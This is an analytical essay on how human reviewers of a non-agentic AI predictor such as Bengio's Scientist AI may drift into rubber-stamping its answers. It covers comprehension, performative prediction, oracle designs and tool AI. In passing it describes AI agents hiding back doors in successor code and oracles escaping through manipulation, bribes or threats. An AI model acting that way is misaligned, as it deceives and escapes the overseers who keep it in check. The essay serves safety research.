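# Rubber-stamping when people reason with a non-agentic AI predictor

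## What the plan asks of the people and of the predictor

A non-agentic AI predictor answers questions, usually with a probability. It has no goals and takes no actions of its own. Some researchers hope to use very capable predictors on the hardest problems in AI safety. People would form hypotheses, put questions to the predictor, weigh its answers and decide what to build. This works only if the people keep thinking. Rubber-stamping means approving an answer as its reviewer without any reasoning that could have led to rejection. People may drift into it, while still calling themselves reviewers, if the predictor is nearly always right and the reasons behind its answers are hard to follow.

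The proposal grew out of a worry about agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. How much agency a system has depends on how intelligent it is, how strongly it pursues goals and how much it can do. The leading AI companies now build agents, and having them research how to make superintelligent AI safe is tempting but risky, because an agent with goals of its own may have a reason to cheat. For example, it could propose code for its successor with a back door that no person can detect.

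A predictor without goals would have no such motive. Bengio and colleagues want to use one, which they call Scientist AI, to help human scientists work out whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, and if so, how. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes it as a prominent example of the many proposals that rely on calibrated probability judgements instead of goal-directed action.

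### One question and three ways to respond

Suppose a team has a design for a new AI system and wants to know whether the system will stay safe. The team writes a query made up of a context and a statement. The context holds the design documents, the training procedure and the test results so far. The statement might be "A system built to this design will not work covertly against its operators in its first year of use." The predictor gives the statement a probability of 0.98.

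If the predictor is calibrated, 98% of the statements to which it assigns a probability of 0.98 turn out to be true. Calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful, though. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to separate true statements from false ones. Even if a predictor has both, a design with a 0.98 probability of not being treacherous could still be treacherous, and the team has to decide whether to accept that 2% risk.

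The team might work the question out by listing the ways the design could fail and what would have to be true for each failure not to happen, then putting those narrower statements to the predictor as well. If the predictor's answer drops from 0.98 to 0.70 when they add to the context the assumption that the operators will later let the system alter its own training, they have something to investigate. They may end up disagreeing with the 0.98, or agreeing with it for reasons they can state. The predictor's answer carries weight, probably a lot, but it is one piece of evidence among several.

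The team might instead defer, adopting the answer because the predictor gave it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes deference as relying on another entity because it seems more capable than oneself. This is nothing to be ashamed of, since most people defer to their doctor. If the team defers openly, it records that nobody present could assess the design, that the predictor gave 0.98, and that the team accepted the remaining risk. Anyone who reads the records can then see that the assurance came from the predictor.

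A team may also hold a meeting, hear the number and a summary of the explanation, and record that the safety committee examined the design and approved it. If nothing anyone thought or did in the meeting could have led to a rejection, the committee rubber-stamped the design. This is harmful because a later reader of the minutes will count two checks, the predictor's and the committee's, when only the predictor's took place. British data protection law similarly treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it, and the regulator, the ICO, has long told organisations that this involvement must be active and more than a token gesture.

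Philosophers disagree about how far people should openly defer to a machine. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) rejects the view that the output of a demonstrably superior AI system should replace a person's own reasons altogether. Lange argues that such systems are opaque, that their authority tends to reinforce itself, and that they lack the signs by which people notice that an expert is failing. The output should instead count as a contributing reason alongside the person's own, in Lange's view. This favours the team that works the question out, though Lange grants that the approach is demanding in practice. It is most demanding for people who have few reasons of their own to weigh alongside the machine's output.

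All three teams might approve the same design. If the 0.98 is badly wrong, the team that did the work has some chance of noticing. The team that deferred has no chance, and knows it. The committee has no chance either, but someone reading its minutes would think it had one.

Automation bias is related to rubber-stamping and easy to confuse with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. In aviation and monitoring tasks, it has led people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the automated system failed to flag. In the example, the team might explain away a strange test run that an engineer remembers because of the 0.98, or nobody might look for a kind of failure that the predictor did not mention. The report cites a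 randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they thought well of AI.

Automation bias is a fault in how a person weighs evidence, so even a conscientious reviewer can have it. A rubber-stamping committee doesn't weigh the evidence at all, yet it can go on for years without a visible error as long as the answers it approves are correct. This makes rubber-stamping harder to study than automation bias. An experiment that plants wrong advice and counts the people who follow it measures over-reliance, but it shows little about what people were thinking when they followed correct advice.

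### Why an answer can arrive without the understanding

What the committee lacks is comprehension: being able to explain why a conclusion holds and how it would change if the facts were different. The idea comes from philosophers who write about understanding, and Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives one of the most exact versions. On her account, a person who understands why some claim *p* is true judges that *p*, judges that *q* is the reason, and can do six things in suitable circumstances:

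- follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
- explain why *p* in their own words;
- draw the conclusion *p* from the information that *q*;
- supply the explanation *q* when given *p*;
- draw the conclusion *p′* from *q′*, where these are similar to *p* and *q* but not identical;
- supply the explanation *q′* when given *p′*.

The last two abilities matter most here. Let *p* be "this design will stay safe" and *q* be "the system has no means of altering its own training". Suppose someone proposes a small change that would let the system choose some of its own training data. A researcher who understands why *q* supports *p* sees at once that *q* may no longer be true. A researcher who only accepted *p* is likely to miss this, because the change is small and the original design scored 0.98.

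Philosophers call it testimony when someone is told something and believes it on the teller's word. Testimony passes on knowledge easily. A traveller who hears from a reliable source that the train leaves at 4:15 now knows when it leaves. Hills argues that testimony usually does not pass on understanding, because understanding consists of abilities, which people acquire by practice. She adds that someone can know *why p* and still be unable to handle a similar case, *p′*. When a predictor returns an explanation trace, the intermediate statements on which its answer rests, a team can take the trace on trust just as it took the answer. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, users of AI chatbots appear to do something like this already, treating both the answer and its purported explanation as authoritative.

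Other philosophers think Hills makes understanding too hard to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) sets out their replies. In Stephen Grimm's example, a person arrives late to a meeting and says "traffic", and the listener seems to understand at once why the person was late, just from being told. Kenneth Boyd and others conclude that understanding passes from one person to another well enough when the listener already has the right background concepts. That seems correct. "Traffic" works because everyone in the room knows about roads and cars. Safety researchers may have the equivalent background for a modest change to a familiar system, but they are much less likely to have it for a design so new that they needed a superhuman predictor to assess it. Without that background, they could be given an explanation that is true, complete and in plain English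 and still be unable to use it.

Changing the case and seeing whether the researchers get the new answer right unaided is a better test of their understanding than asking them whether they understood. Their own reports would not settle the matter, because the same encyclopedia entry describes the psychologist Frank Keil's finding that people often believe they know how a helicopter achieves lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are quite wrong.

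Hills writes about moral questions, which many people feel they ought to decide for themselves, and she assumes that trusting a friend on a factual matter is usually fine. Whether an AI design will behave well is a factual matter. Her account therefore explains what comprehension is and why being given the answer does not guarantee it, but a separate argument is needed for why people should want comprehension here.

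### Why an honest predictor is not enough

The plan involves assurance both that the predictor does not deceive its users and that they know why its answer is right. An advocate of the plan might hope that the first makes the second unnecessary. People trust calculators and tide tables without being able to reproduce their results, and the advocate could argue that they can trust a predictor with an excellent record in the same way.

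Part of the reply is that people trust calculators because they have long experience of calculators getting the same kind of question right. They have no such experience with predictions about superintelligent designs. A predictor's record would have to come from other questions, whose answers people could safely check, and the team would be betting that the predictor is also reliable about superintelligent designs. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that an overly optimistic safety assessment can lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone catches the mistake.

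*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the newest statement of the Scientist AI plan, uses "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic. It says that an honest predictor can still be mistaken, and its safety argument does not cover harm from such mistakes.

The rival plan, in which agents automate safety research, shows how much this leaves open. As Bowkis and colleagues describe it, the end product is a figure much like the team's 0.98: a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that even if the agents don't sabotage the work, the plan could fail because people approve a compelling assessment with undetected errors in it. One cause is that developers train agents to win human approval, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers are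 least likely to catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar point about training on users' preferences, since users like fluent, agreeable and confident outputs even when these make them less sceptical.

A predictor built to Bengio's design should neither commit sabotage nor try to please people, because nothing in its training rewards either. Other causes on Bowkis and colleagues' list would remain. The predictor could still make mistakes unlike any a human would make, or base its answers on arguments that people cannot follow. Both are failures of comprehension, which can occur even when the predictor is honest.

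The people also choose the questions. A predictor assesses the statement it receives, and the team's example statement covered only covert action against the operators within one year. The predictor could correctly give 0.98 to a design that becomes dangerous in its third year or does harm openly. Only someone who understands what could go wrong will notice that the query left it out.

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues make it a core safety requirement that humans understand why the system produces its outputs. They also describe how a predictor can turn into an agent when someone repeatedly asks it what to do to achieve a goal, does it, and feeds the results into the next query. They present this as a form of misuse, to be dealt with by guardrails (checks that block an output or action when the predicted probability of harm is too high), security and law. But a well-meaning team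 creates the same loop when it asks for the best next step, approves it without thinking, carries it out and reports back, because rubber-stamping removes the human judgement that would break the loop. This is a milder case than an agent with secret aims, since the goal still comes from the team. However, Bengio and colleagues also warn that the dangers of goal-seeking could return whenever people ask the system for plans of action.

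People may rubber-stamp answers simply because there are too many to check, even if none is superhumanly difficult. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too hard for experts to understand. They report that AI writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. Researchers at these companies work with agents, which hand over finished work. A predictor that only answers questions would leave more for people to do, though how much more depends on how many questions they ask and how quickly they want to move.

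Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approving AI-written output without understanding it is meaningless. That is a little too strong for a predictor. If the predictor is reliable, a team that openly defers to it has real assurance, which comes from the predictor. The team's approval adds no further assurance if its members don't understand the output.

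## Scientist AI and what its safety argument leaves to the people

How well a team can understand a predictor's answer depends partly on how the predictor produces it. The designers of Scientist AI have written a good deal about how it would produce answers and how to keep it from acquiring goals, but much less about the people who would read those answers.

### From theories to a probability

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues divide the system into a world model, which generates causal theories that could explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They want both because working out what follows from a theory can be much harder than stating it. In Go, for example, the rules are a world model that fits on one page of code, but strong play takes a large neural network.

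The world model keeps many theories and weights each one by its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observations if the theory were true. The prior favours short theories, halving with each extra bit in a theory's description. A theory ten bits longer than another therefore has about a thousandth of the other's prior, and needs to make the observations about a thousand times more probable to get the same weight.

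The inference machine receives a question *X*, including any context, and a possible answer *Y*. It returns the probability of *Y* given *X*. In the ideal case this is an average over all the theories *T*:

P(*Y* | *X*, data) = Σ P(*T* | *X*, data) × P(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

Suppose that only two theories of how AI systems acquire goals are consistent with the data. Under the leading theory, which has a weight of 0.95, the team's design has a 0.999 probability of staying safe. Under its rival, which has a weight of 0.05, that probability is 0.62. The weighted average is 0.98, the answer in the earlier example, and about 95% of the remaining risk comes from the rival theory, which is probably wrong. A system that simply picked the best theory would have answered 0.999. Bengio and colleagues use averages to avoid this overconfidence. But a team that asks only for the leading explanation will hear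 about the theory under which the design is almost certainly safe.

No computer can sum over every possible theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the result. More computing power should bring the approximation closer to the ideal value, though it can't make up for missing data.

Under the proposal, the finished system would speed up science, act as a guardrail on AI agents, and help with research on safe superintelligence. In that research, human scientists would want to know whether safety can be guaranteed or only assured with some probability, which experiments would decide between rival hypotheses, and whether any research path would let them be confident of each step before taking it.

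Bengio and colleagues describe the division of labour more fully for science in general. The system weighs theories and proposes experiments that are likely to reduce the uncertainty between them. People perform or simulate the experiments, and the results go into the next round. The system therefore forms much of the hypotheses, while people choose the topic and decide what to do with the results. For superintelligence, Bengio and colleagues call for serious red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a proposal). They explain why researchers could trust the system not to fool them, but not how researchers would understand an answer well enough to reject it.

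### What a reader can ask for

People may be able to follow the theories. The prior favours short ones, and the world model should break a large theory into many small causal mechanisms, each with only a few variables and written in ordinary language or mathematics. Human science is structured in much the same way, and people can learn it.

The inference machine is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues require that humans understand the system's outputs, but they accept that its intuitive answer, often the more precise one, will generally stay uninterpretable. They compare this to a physicist who knows the laws that govern flowing water but may be unable to explain how their brain makes fast, useful guesses about where water will go. Similarly, someone can know every rule of Go and have no idea why a particular move wins.

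Their remedy is to have the system summarize its reasons and let a user question them. The user can ask why any part of the summary holds, then ask the same about the answer, and so on. They compare this to scientists reviewing one another's work. They also say that another AI could ask the questions, which might well catch errors but wouldn't help people understand the reasoning any better.

Suppose a summary makes five statements and each statement rests on five more. Four levels of this contain 780 statements, and reading them all at ten minutes each would take 130 hours for one answer. A sensible reader would open only some of them, starting with those that have the lowest probabilities. This is a good way to find where the predictor is unsure, but it won't find the confident errors that a human reviewer is there to catch.

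Long chains also make doubt hard to notice, because each step adds only a little. The probability that every statement in a chain is true is the product of the conditional probabilities. If a chain has 50 statements, each with a probability of 0.999 given that the ones before it are true, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.95. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find none worth disputing, yet the chain has about a one-in-twenty chance of containing a false statement.

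The system keeps no memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues want each query to go to a fresh copy, because an agent could store its goals in a lasting internal state. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves the reader, or some program around the predictor, to keep track of the argument from one question to the next.

Interrogation can still be useful. When human science already has good theories about a question, an expert may need only a few well-chosen follow-ups. Interrogation takes more effort the further the question is from what the expert knows, so it is likely to take the most effort for superintelligent designs.

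### How the 2026 safety argument works

In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues set out a more formal version of the design, meant to address the danger that a system trained only to predict might still pick up hidden goals.

Most text records what somebody claimed, and people make claims for many reasons. A step called contextualization therefore rewrites the training data to separate claims from facts. A sentence from a Flat Earth Society web page becomes a record that the society made this claim in 2025, so more pages like it would mostly teach the system about the people who write them. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements go in as facts. When the system explains why someone made a claim, it must also assign a probability to the claim being true. Users can then ask about the world instead of asking what a person would say about it.

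The Predictor is the part that learns from these records. Its training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning nothing in it may reward, penalize or select a version of the Predictor for what happens after people receive its answers. The developers may not even choose between two saved versions based on which did better in use. They may add these outcomes to a later dataset as ordinary records and train a new Predictor on it. The Predictor can still forecast the consequences of its own answers.

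A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that bear on a query, somewhat as a mathematician sketches a proof before deciding whether to believe a conjecture. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system can improve its answer by averaging over several sets of them. It can also show the statements to the user as an explanation trace. A trace from one set shows only one contribution to the average, and other sets may have raised or lowered the final probability.

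The Explainer is meant to improve predictions, and helping a reader is a by-product. This may be hard to change, because rewarding the Explainer for explanations that readers understand would mean rewarding it for the effect of its output on people, which is the kind of signal that consequence-invariant training is designed to exclude. Developers could train a separate program to turn traces into better prose, but the safety argument would not cover that program.

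Before an answer is released, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer. Whoever sets the threshold needs to know that the guardrail measures the increase in log-odds, so doubling a one-in-a-million risk counts about as much as doubling a 1% risk.

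The central theorem concerns "dangerous" Predictors, those that would raise the odds of the harm beyond a set limit even with the guardrail in place. It puts a ceiling on the chance that training produces one. The ceiling is the product of two quantities:

- the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with about the same training loss, before training begins;
- the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group.

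For example, if at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in any such group at the start, and training can make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a thousand. The proof takes only a few lines, but it is harder to show that the two quantities are small.

Bengio and colleagues expect the initial share to be tiny because serious harm should take many wrong answers that fit together. In their example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. They expect the factor for training to be modest because training contains no signal that points towards harm.

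They offer the chatbot figure as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. A neural network that misreads one subtle form of manipulation will probably misread it in the next conversation too, so ten thousand errors could come from one misunderstanding. They recognise that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous, but argue that it should be rare and that training has no reason to favour it. This seems plausible, but it is an argument about what neural networks tend to be like, and only experiments can settle it. They say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. A search that found many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that they are rare, but failing to find any would not prove it.

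### The people in the argument

The argument covers hidden goals that arise in the Predictor itself. It excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and harm from people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also leave out hostile queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio co-leads, is developing the system and gives much the same limits in plain language in its press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

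The safety argument excludes honest mistakes, and this is the exclusion that matters most to a team with a new design. The argument measures safety against the best conclusion that the available data support, and the paper treats whether those data reveal the relevant hazards as a separate question. No dataset yet contains the history of a superintelligent system, so the Predictor could match that best conclusion perfectly and still be wrong about such a system.

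The Predictor should at least express its doubt, and the paper gives reasons to expect this. It shows that, if the paper's assumptions hold, enough training will make it vanishingly rare for the Predictor to be confident on a query where the ideal answer would be uncertain. But this means rare among the queries people actually ask. One badly overconfident answer about a superintelligent design would barely change the overall rate of overconfidence among ten thousand good answers about chemistry and software. The paper warns that overconfident answers may remain, and compares them to well-established scientific theories that fail when tested under new conditions.

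Whether the theorem's reasoning applies also depends on how the team behaves. The theorem concerns harms that require either many wrong answers or very large errors. If a laboratory checks a design in several independent ways before building it, a disaster probably requires many things to go wrong, but if it builds whatever scores above 0.95, a single moderately wrong answer may be enough. Deferring to the predictor can therefore allow an ordinary mistake to cause a harm that is nearly impossible according to the argument.

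Bengio and colleagues give people several jobs. Someone has to specify the harmful event that the guardrail looks for, which they call a very important and difficult normative question. Someone must also set two risk limits, one for each answer and one for the system's whole period of use, and establish that many individually acceptable answers will not add up to an unacceptable risk. When the code around the Predictor chooses between possible outputs, it must follow explicit criteria that someone has audited.

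They list this last job among the requirements for the full safety case. The word "audited" implies that an auditor could have found a fault. If a committee approves the selection rules the way the earlier committee approved the design, the condition is met only on paper. So rubber-stamping threatens the safety of the predictor as well as the research that people do with it.

The paper doesn't discuss how likely this is. It describes users as people whose wish for agreeable answers could corrupt training, who might misuse the system, or whom it might harm, and it notes that the Predictor may need to forecast how they will react to what it tells them. It doesn't discuss whether users will check an answer, follow a trace or notice that they have stopped doing either. A paper about hidden goals in a predictor need not cover this, but the plan to do safety research with the predictor needs to.

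### Arguments from one part, scores from another

In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical account, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues treat explanations slightly differently. They describe a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator that assigns probabilities to them. Only the estimator has to be neutral. They write that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, but that this does not matter as long as the system can evaluate them impartially.

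The idea comes from the theory of proofs, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can get a lot of use out of a powerful but untrusted prover. For example, a sudoku may be hard to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute, even if they don't trust the person who filled it in.

In Scientist AI, the estimator does the checking. People read the generator's output because it is in words, but their reason to trust the system is the probabilities the estimator assigns. They can't check a probability of 0.97 by reading it, as they could check a sudoku by seeing that each row contains every digit, so they have to rely on the estimator.

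Scientist AI's design does discourage the crudest tricks. If an argument's steps don't support its conclusion, the estimator should give the conclusion a low probability in light of those steps. Bengio and colleagues add that training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with one another. Omission is harder to deal with. A generator might offer five true statements in favour of a proposed system and leave out a sixth that counts against it. The estimator, which may take the sixth into account, gives a 0.70 probability that the system is safe. The reader then has an accurate probability and an argument that makes the system sound much safer than 0.70.

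An alert reader could catch this by asking for the design's probability given only the five statements. If the answer is 0.95, something outside the argument is lowering the number, and the reader can look for it. A hurried reader is more likely to remember the argument, which is vivid and easy to repeat in a meeting, and forget the number. Even when the argument and the number match, the number may rest on different reasons. On Hills's account, a person who holds the right conclusion for the wrong reason does not understand it and will make mistakes when the case changes.

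Fornasiere and colleagues think that making predictions pass through causal statements people can inspect would make preferences in the estimator harder to hide. This helps an auditor who is looking for signs of scheming, but it helps a researcher who wants to learn why a design is safe only to the extent that the inspected statements include those that determined the prediction.

They also sketch an interface for the general public and suggest that two restrictions might be enough to make it safe. Users could ask only about facts, and could not ask how agents would behave. The second rule is meant to stop people from asking, for instance, what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. It also seems to rule out the team's question, which is about how an advanced AI system, itself an agent, will behave. Safety researchers would need wider access than the public, and their questions would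 be among the hardest to make safe with simple rules.

### When the answer changes the outcome

A forecast about a laboratory's own project, unlike a weather forecast, may change what it predicts, because the laboratory will read it. Researchers call this effect performative prediction.

Suppose the laboratory runs an extra month of tests on any design that the predictor gives less than a 0.95 chance of staying safe, and repairs whatever the tests find. A design has a 0.97 chance of staying safe if it goes through the tests and a 0.80 chance if it skips them. If the predictor answers 0.97, the laboratory skips the tests and the true chance becomes 0.80. If it answers 0.80, the laboratory runs the tests and the true chance becomes 0.97, so no answer stays correct once the laboratory acts on it.

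In other cases more than one answer is correct. Imagine that two approaches to safe AI are competing for funding and are equally likely to succeed. Every laboratory asks the predictor how likely approach A is to win, then funds A if the probability is above 0.5 and B if it is below. A has a 0.9 chance of winning if every laboratory funds it and a 0.1 chance if none does, so the predictor would be right whether it answered 0.9 or 0.1. Both answers are perfectly calibrated, so nobody could detect the problem from its record.

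Bengio and colleagues write the condition for a consistent answer as an equation, in which *Q* is the Predictor and "do" means that someone sets the released answer to *q*:

*q* = *Q*(*Y* | *X*, do(released answer = *q*))

The released probability must equal the Predictor's estimate that accounts for the effect of the release. If no number meets this condition, the surrounding code can release the one that comes closest. In the testing example, that number is just under 0.95, which is about 0.02 too low and leads the laboratory to run the tests. If several numbers meet the condition, the code chooses among them by its audited criteria, for instance by preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm. Training never rewards the Predictor for causing any of these outcomes, so the authors conclude that performative prediction gives it no reason to pursue hidden goals.

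This argument addresses the worry about hidden goals fairly well, but it does less for the people who reason with the predictor. In the funding example, a rule someone wrote in advance would determine which approach the whole field pursues, yet every laboratory would believe it had consulted the evidence.

The problem is smaller when more people judge for themselves, because the outcome then depends less on the prediction. If only one laboratory in ten follows the predictor and the rest make up their own minds, the two consistent answers might be 0.54 and 0.46 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, so it matters little which one the predictor gives. Likewise, if the first laboratory tested every design whatever its score, 0.97 would be the right answer.

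In 2025, Bengio and colleagues favoured asking instead how probable the event would be if nobody ever saw the answer. In the funding example the answer is 0.5, from which the laboratories can correctly conclude that the evidence favours neither approach. A second copy of the system could then assess whether releasing the figure would do harm. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a related training method that uses questions about what would happen if the estimator gave various answers. They say that evaluating such hypotheticals accurately is still an open problem. Heavy deference would probably make it harder, because there would be few examples of what happens when laboratories don't follow the predictor.

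### From research partner to guardrail

By 2026 Bengio was putting more weight on uses in which people do less of the reasoning. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in April, he said he could have communicated the idea better, because he had focused on predictors without goals when the world was asking for agents. He now proposes to start with guardrails for the agents that companies already build, and then to build an agent from the predictor itself.

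A guardrail does not need a person to review each decision, because a program compares the predicted harm with a threshold. People choose the threshold and may review doubtful cases that the system refers to them. Removing the reviewer avoids one form of rubber-stamping. People still defer to the system, but they do so openly, since nobody claims to have reviewed the individual decisions.

However, the safety argument would not fully apply to early guardrails. The 2025 short-term plan is to adapt an existing language model, because that is quicker than training a new system. Bengio and colleagues require a Predictor that was not built from a language model, since language models may have absorbed human drives from the text they imitate. An adapted model could still be a useful filter, and experiments with one could provide evidence for the approach. But people who know that LawZero has published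 a safety theorem may trust the early version more than the theorem justifies.

To build the agent, Bengio proposes a program that uses the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and chooses accordingly. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, pointed out that critics had once objected to the plan because an oracle was so easy to turn into an agent. Bengio replied that the conversion can keep the safety properties if the agent doesn't learn to exploit the predictor's errors. One protection is for the predictor to estimate how reliable its answer is and reject questions on which it is unreliable. In the July release, LawZero said that it was researching these agents and that the published argument does not cover them.

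LawZero still expects Scientist AI to help researchers form hypotheses and reason about probabilities, in AI safety and other fields. But if a trustworthy agent came first, a laboratory would be tempted to hand it the research as well. Such an agent might be unlikely to plant a flaw deliberately, but the other difficulties that Bowkis and colleagues describe, such as unfamiliar mistakes and arguments that nobody can follow, would remain. People would also get less practice at the reasoning they need to deal with them.

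Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable to him. If the bad outcome is a catastrophe, the team's 0.98 fails that test, and the team can reject the design without meeting. A design would have to score above 0.99. It is very hard to establish from experience whether a predictor deserves to be believed at that level, because a well-calibrated one would be wrong less than once in a hundred such cases.

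Wiblin reports that critics expect the approach to be less technically solid in practice than on paper. They also think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading AI systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. The 2026 paper doesn't resolve the first criticism, since it states what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and several of its premises about language and training have yet to be tested experimentally. Fornasiere and colleagues say that this work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

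Money is a large part of the timing problem. According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support, while a full frontier model would cost billions. Bengio argues that the design can reuse most of the data and methods behind current systems, so an AI company could adopt it without starting again. Asked why none had, he said that he had not yet published the mathematics, which he did three months later, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already do.

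## Earlier plans with a human reasoner: oracles, tool AI, cyborgism and conditioned predictors

Scientist AI has several predecessors. Since at least 2012, researchers have looked for ways to get useful thinking out of a very capable AI without letting it act in the world. Their plans differ in how much of the thinking they leave to people, and so in what a person must understand for the plan to work.

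### Oracles

An oracle is an AI that does nothing except answer questions. It does the reasoning, and people ask the questions and act on the answers. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable challenges even in this narrow role. An oracle with goals of its own might use its answers to get free, by pretending to be benevolent, offering bribes, making threats, or giving advice whose effects eventually lead to its release.

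In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a worst case in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle is motivated to escape and at least one of its possible answers would let it do so. They propose two designs, which remove either its incentive or its opportunity to escape by giving that answer.

In the first design, the counterfactual oracle, the operators usually switch the oracle off without any reward and only then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" happens: nobody reads the answer, and an automated system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the oracle on its accuracy. The reward is

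*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, *S* is the score, and *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. An answer that manipulates its reader earns nothing, because the oracle earns rewards only for answers without readers.

The score has to be a proper scoring rule, such as −(*F* − *o*)², which gives the highest average score when the oracle reports the expected value of *F*. If a company is equally likely to make a profit of 4 or 8, the answer 6 scores −4 on average and the answer 8 scores −8, so the oracle does best by answering 6. Because the oracle is scored only when its answer is erased, it gives the value it expects if nobody reads the answer. Bengio and colleagues favoured the same kind of question in 2025 to avoid self-fulfilling predictions.

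Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When investors and customers saw it, they reacted, and the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after the prediction of 6 was published. For that company, only a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true. A reader therefore needs to know that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction, and to work out how reading it changes the outcome.

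Even a reader who knows this may not understand why the number is right. Suppose the oracle honestly gives a 0.98 probability that the team's design will stay safe. The automated system can't reward it for making the reason clear, because nobody reads the answers that the system scores. The team can ask several narrower questions at once, since the scores add up, and use the answers to work out what the 0.98 depends on. But each question needs an outcome that the system can check. Asking whether a medical treatment will work, for example, is useful only if someone tests the treatment whenever an erasure happens. For the design, the team would have to build and run it without having read the forecast. If erasures happen once in a hundred questions, the team must accept a 1% chance of doing this with every design it asks about, including the dangerous ones.

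The other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a list of answers that its operators believe are harmless. If they think any message of up to five bits is safe, the list can have 32 entries. Asking two oracles for half each of a ten-bit answer isn't safe unless the operators can verify one half before asking for the other, because each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

Limiting an oracle to very short answers protects people from manipulation but leaves them understanding less, since even a short paragraph of explanation contains hundreds of bits. A team that receives only a "yes" can defer to it or ignore it, but can't examine the reasoning behind it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that an oracle could pick the most promising project from a list of research proposals. The operators would fund that project and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according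 to how much better its choice did. After many rounds, the operators might have strong evidence that the oracle picks good projects without knowing what makes them good.

### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute's researchers took it for granted that a question-answering AI would be an agent, and that the oracle in the 2012 paper was just a confined agent. Karnofsky was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and he was explaining why he would not recommend donations to the institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI.

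The idea for an alternative came from ordinary software such as Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. The program has no goal that it could advance by tricking the driver.

Karnofsky described a tool as software that calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. It then summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results and other actions that score well. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. He argued that in nearly all modern software, programmers can keep the calculation and choose whether the software summarizes it or acts on it.

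The person using a tool chooses the measure, compares the options and makes the decision. To do this well, they need to understand each option's consequences enough to notice what the measure left out. A driver can do this easily because they know that the fastest route passes a school at closing time and that this matters. Karnofsky hoped people could do the same for AI safety. He expected a very capable tool to show them its reasoning clearly and let them safely test any goal they were considering giving an agent.

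Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that the summary hides much of the difficulty. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations with a score at the end of each. Likewise, a tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, and people could not check for themselves that the protein folds as predicted.

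The argument is that a tool is valuable for hard problems because it finds plans that people would miss, by searching far more possibilities than a person can. The case for a plan rests on that whole search, so any summary short enough to read leaves most of it out. The person has to trust that the missing part contains nothing important, which is what they were supposed to judge.

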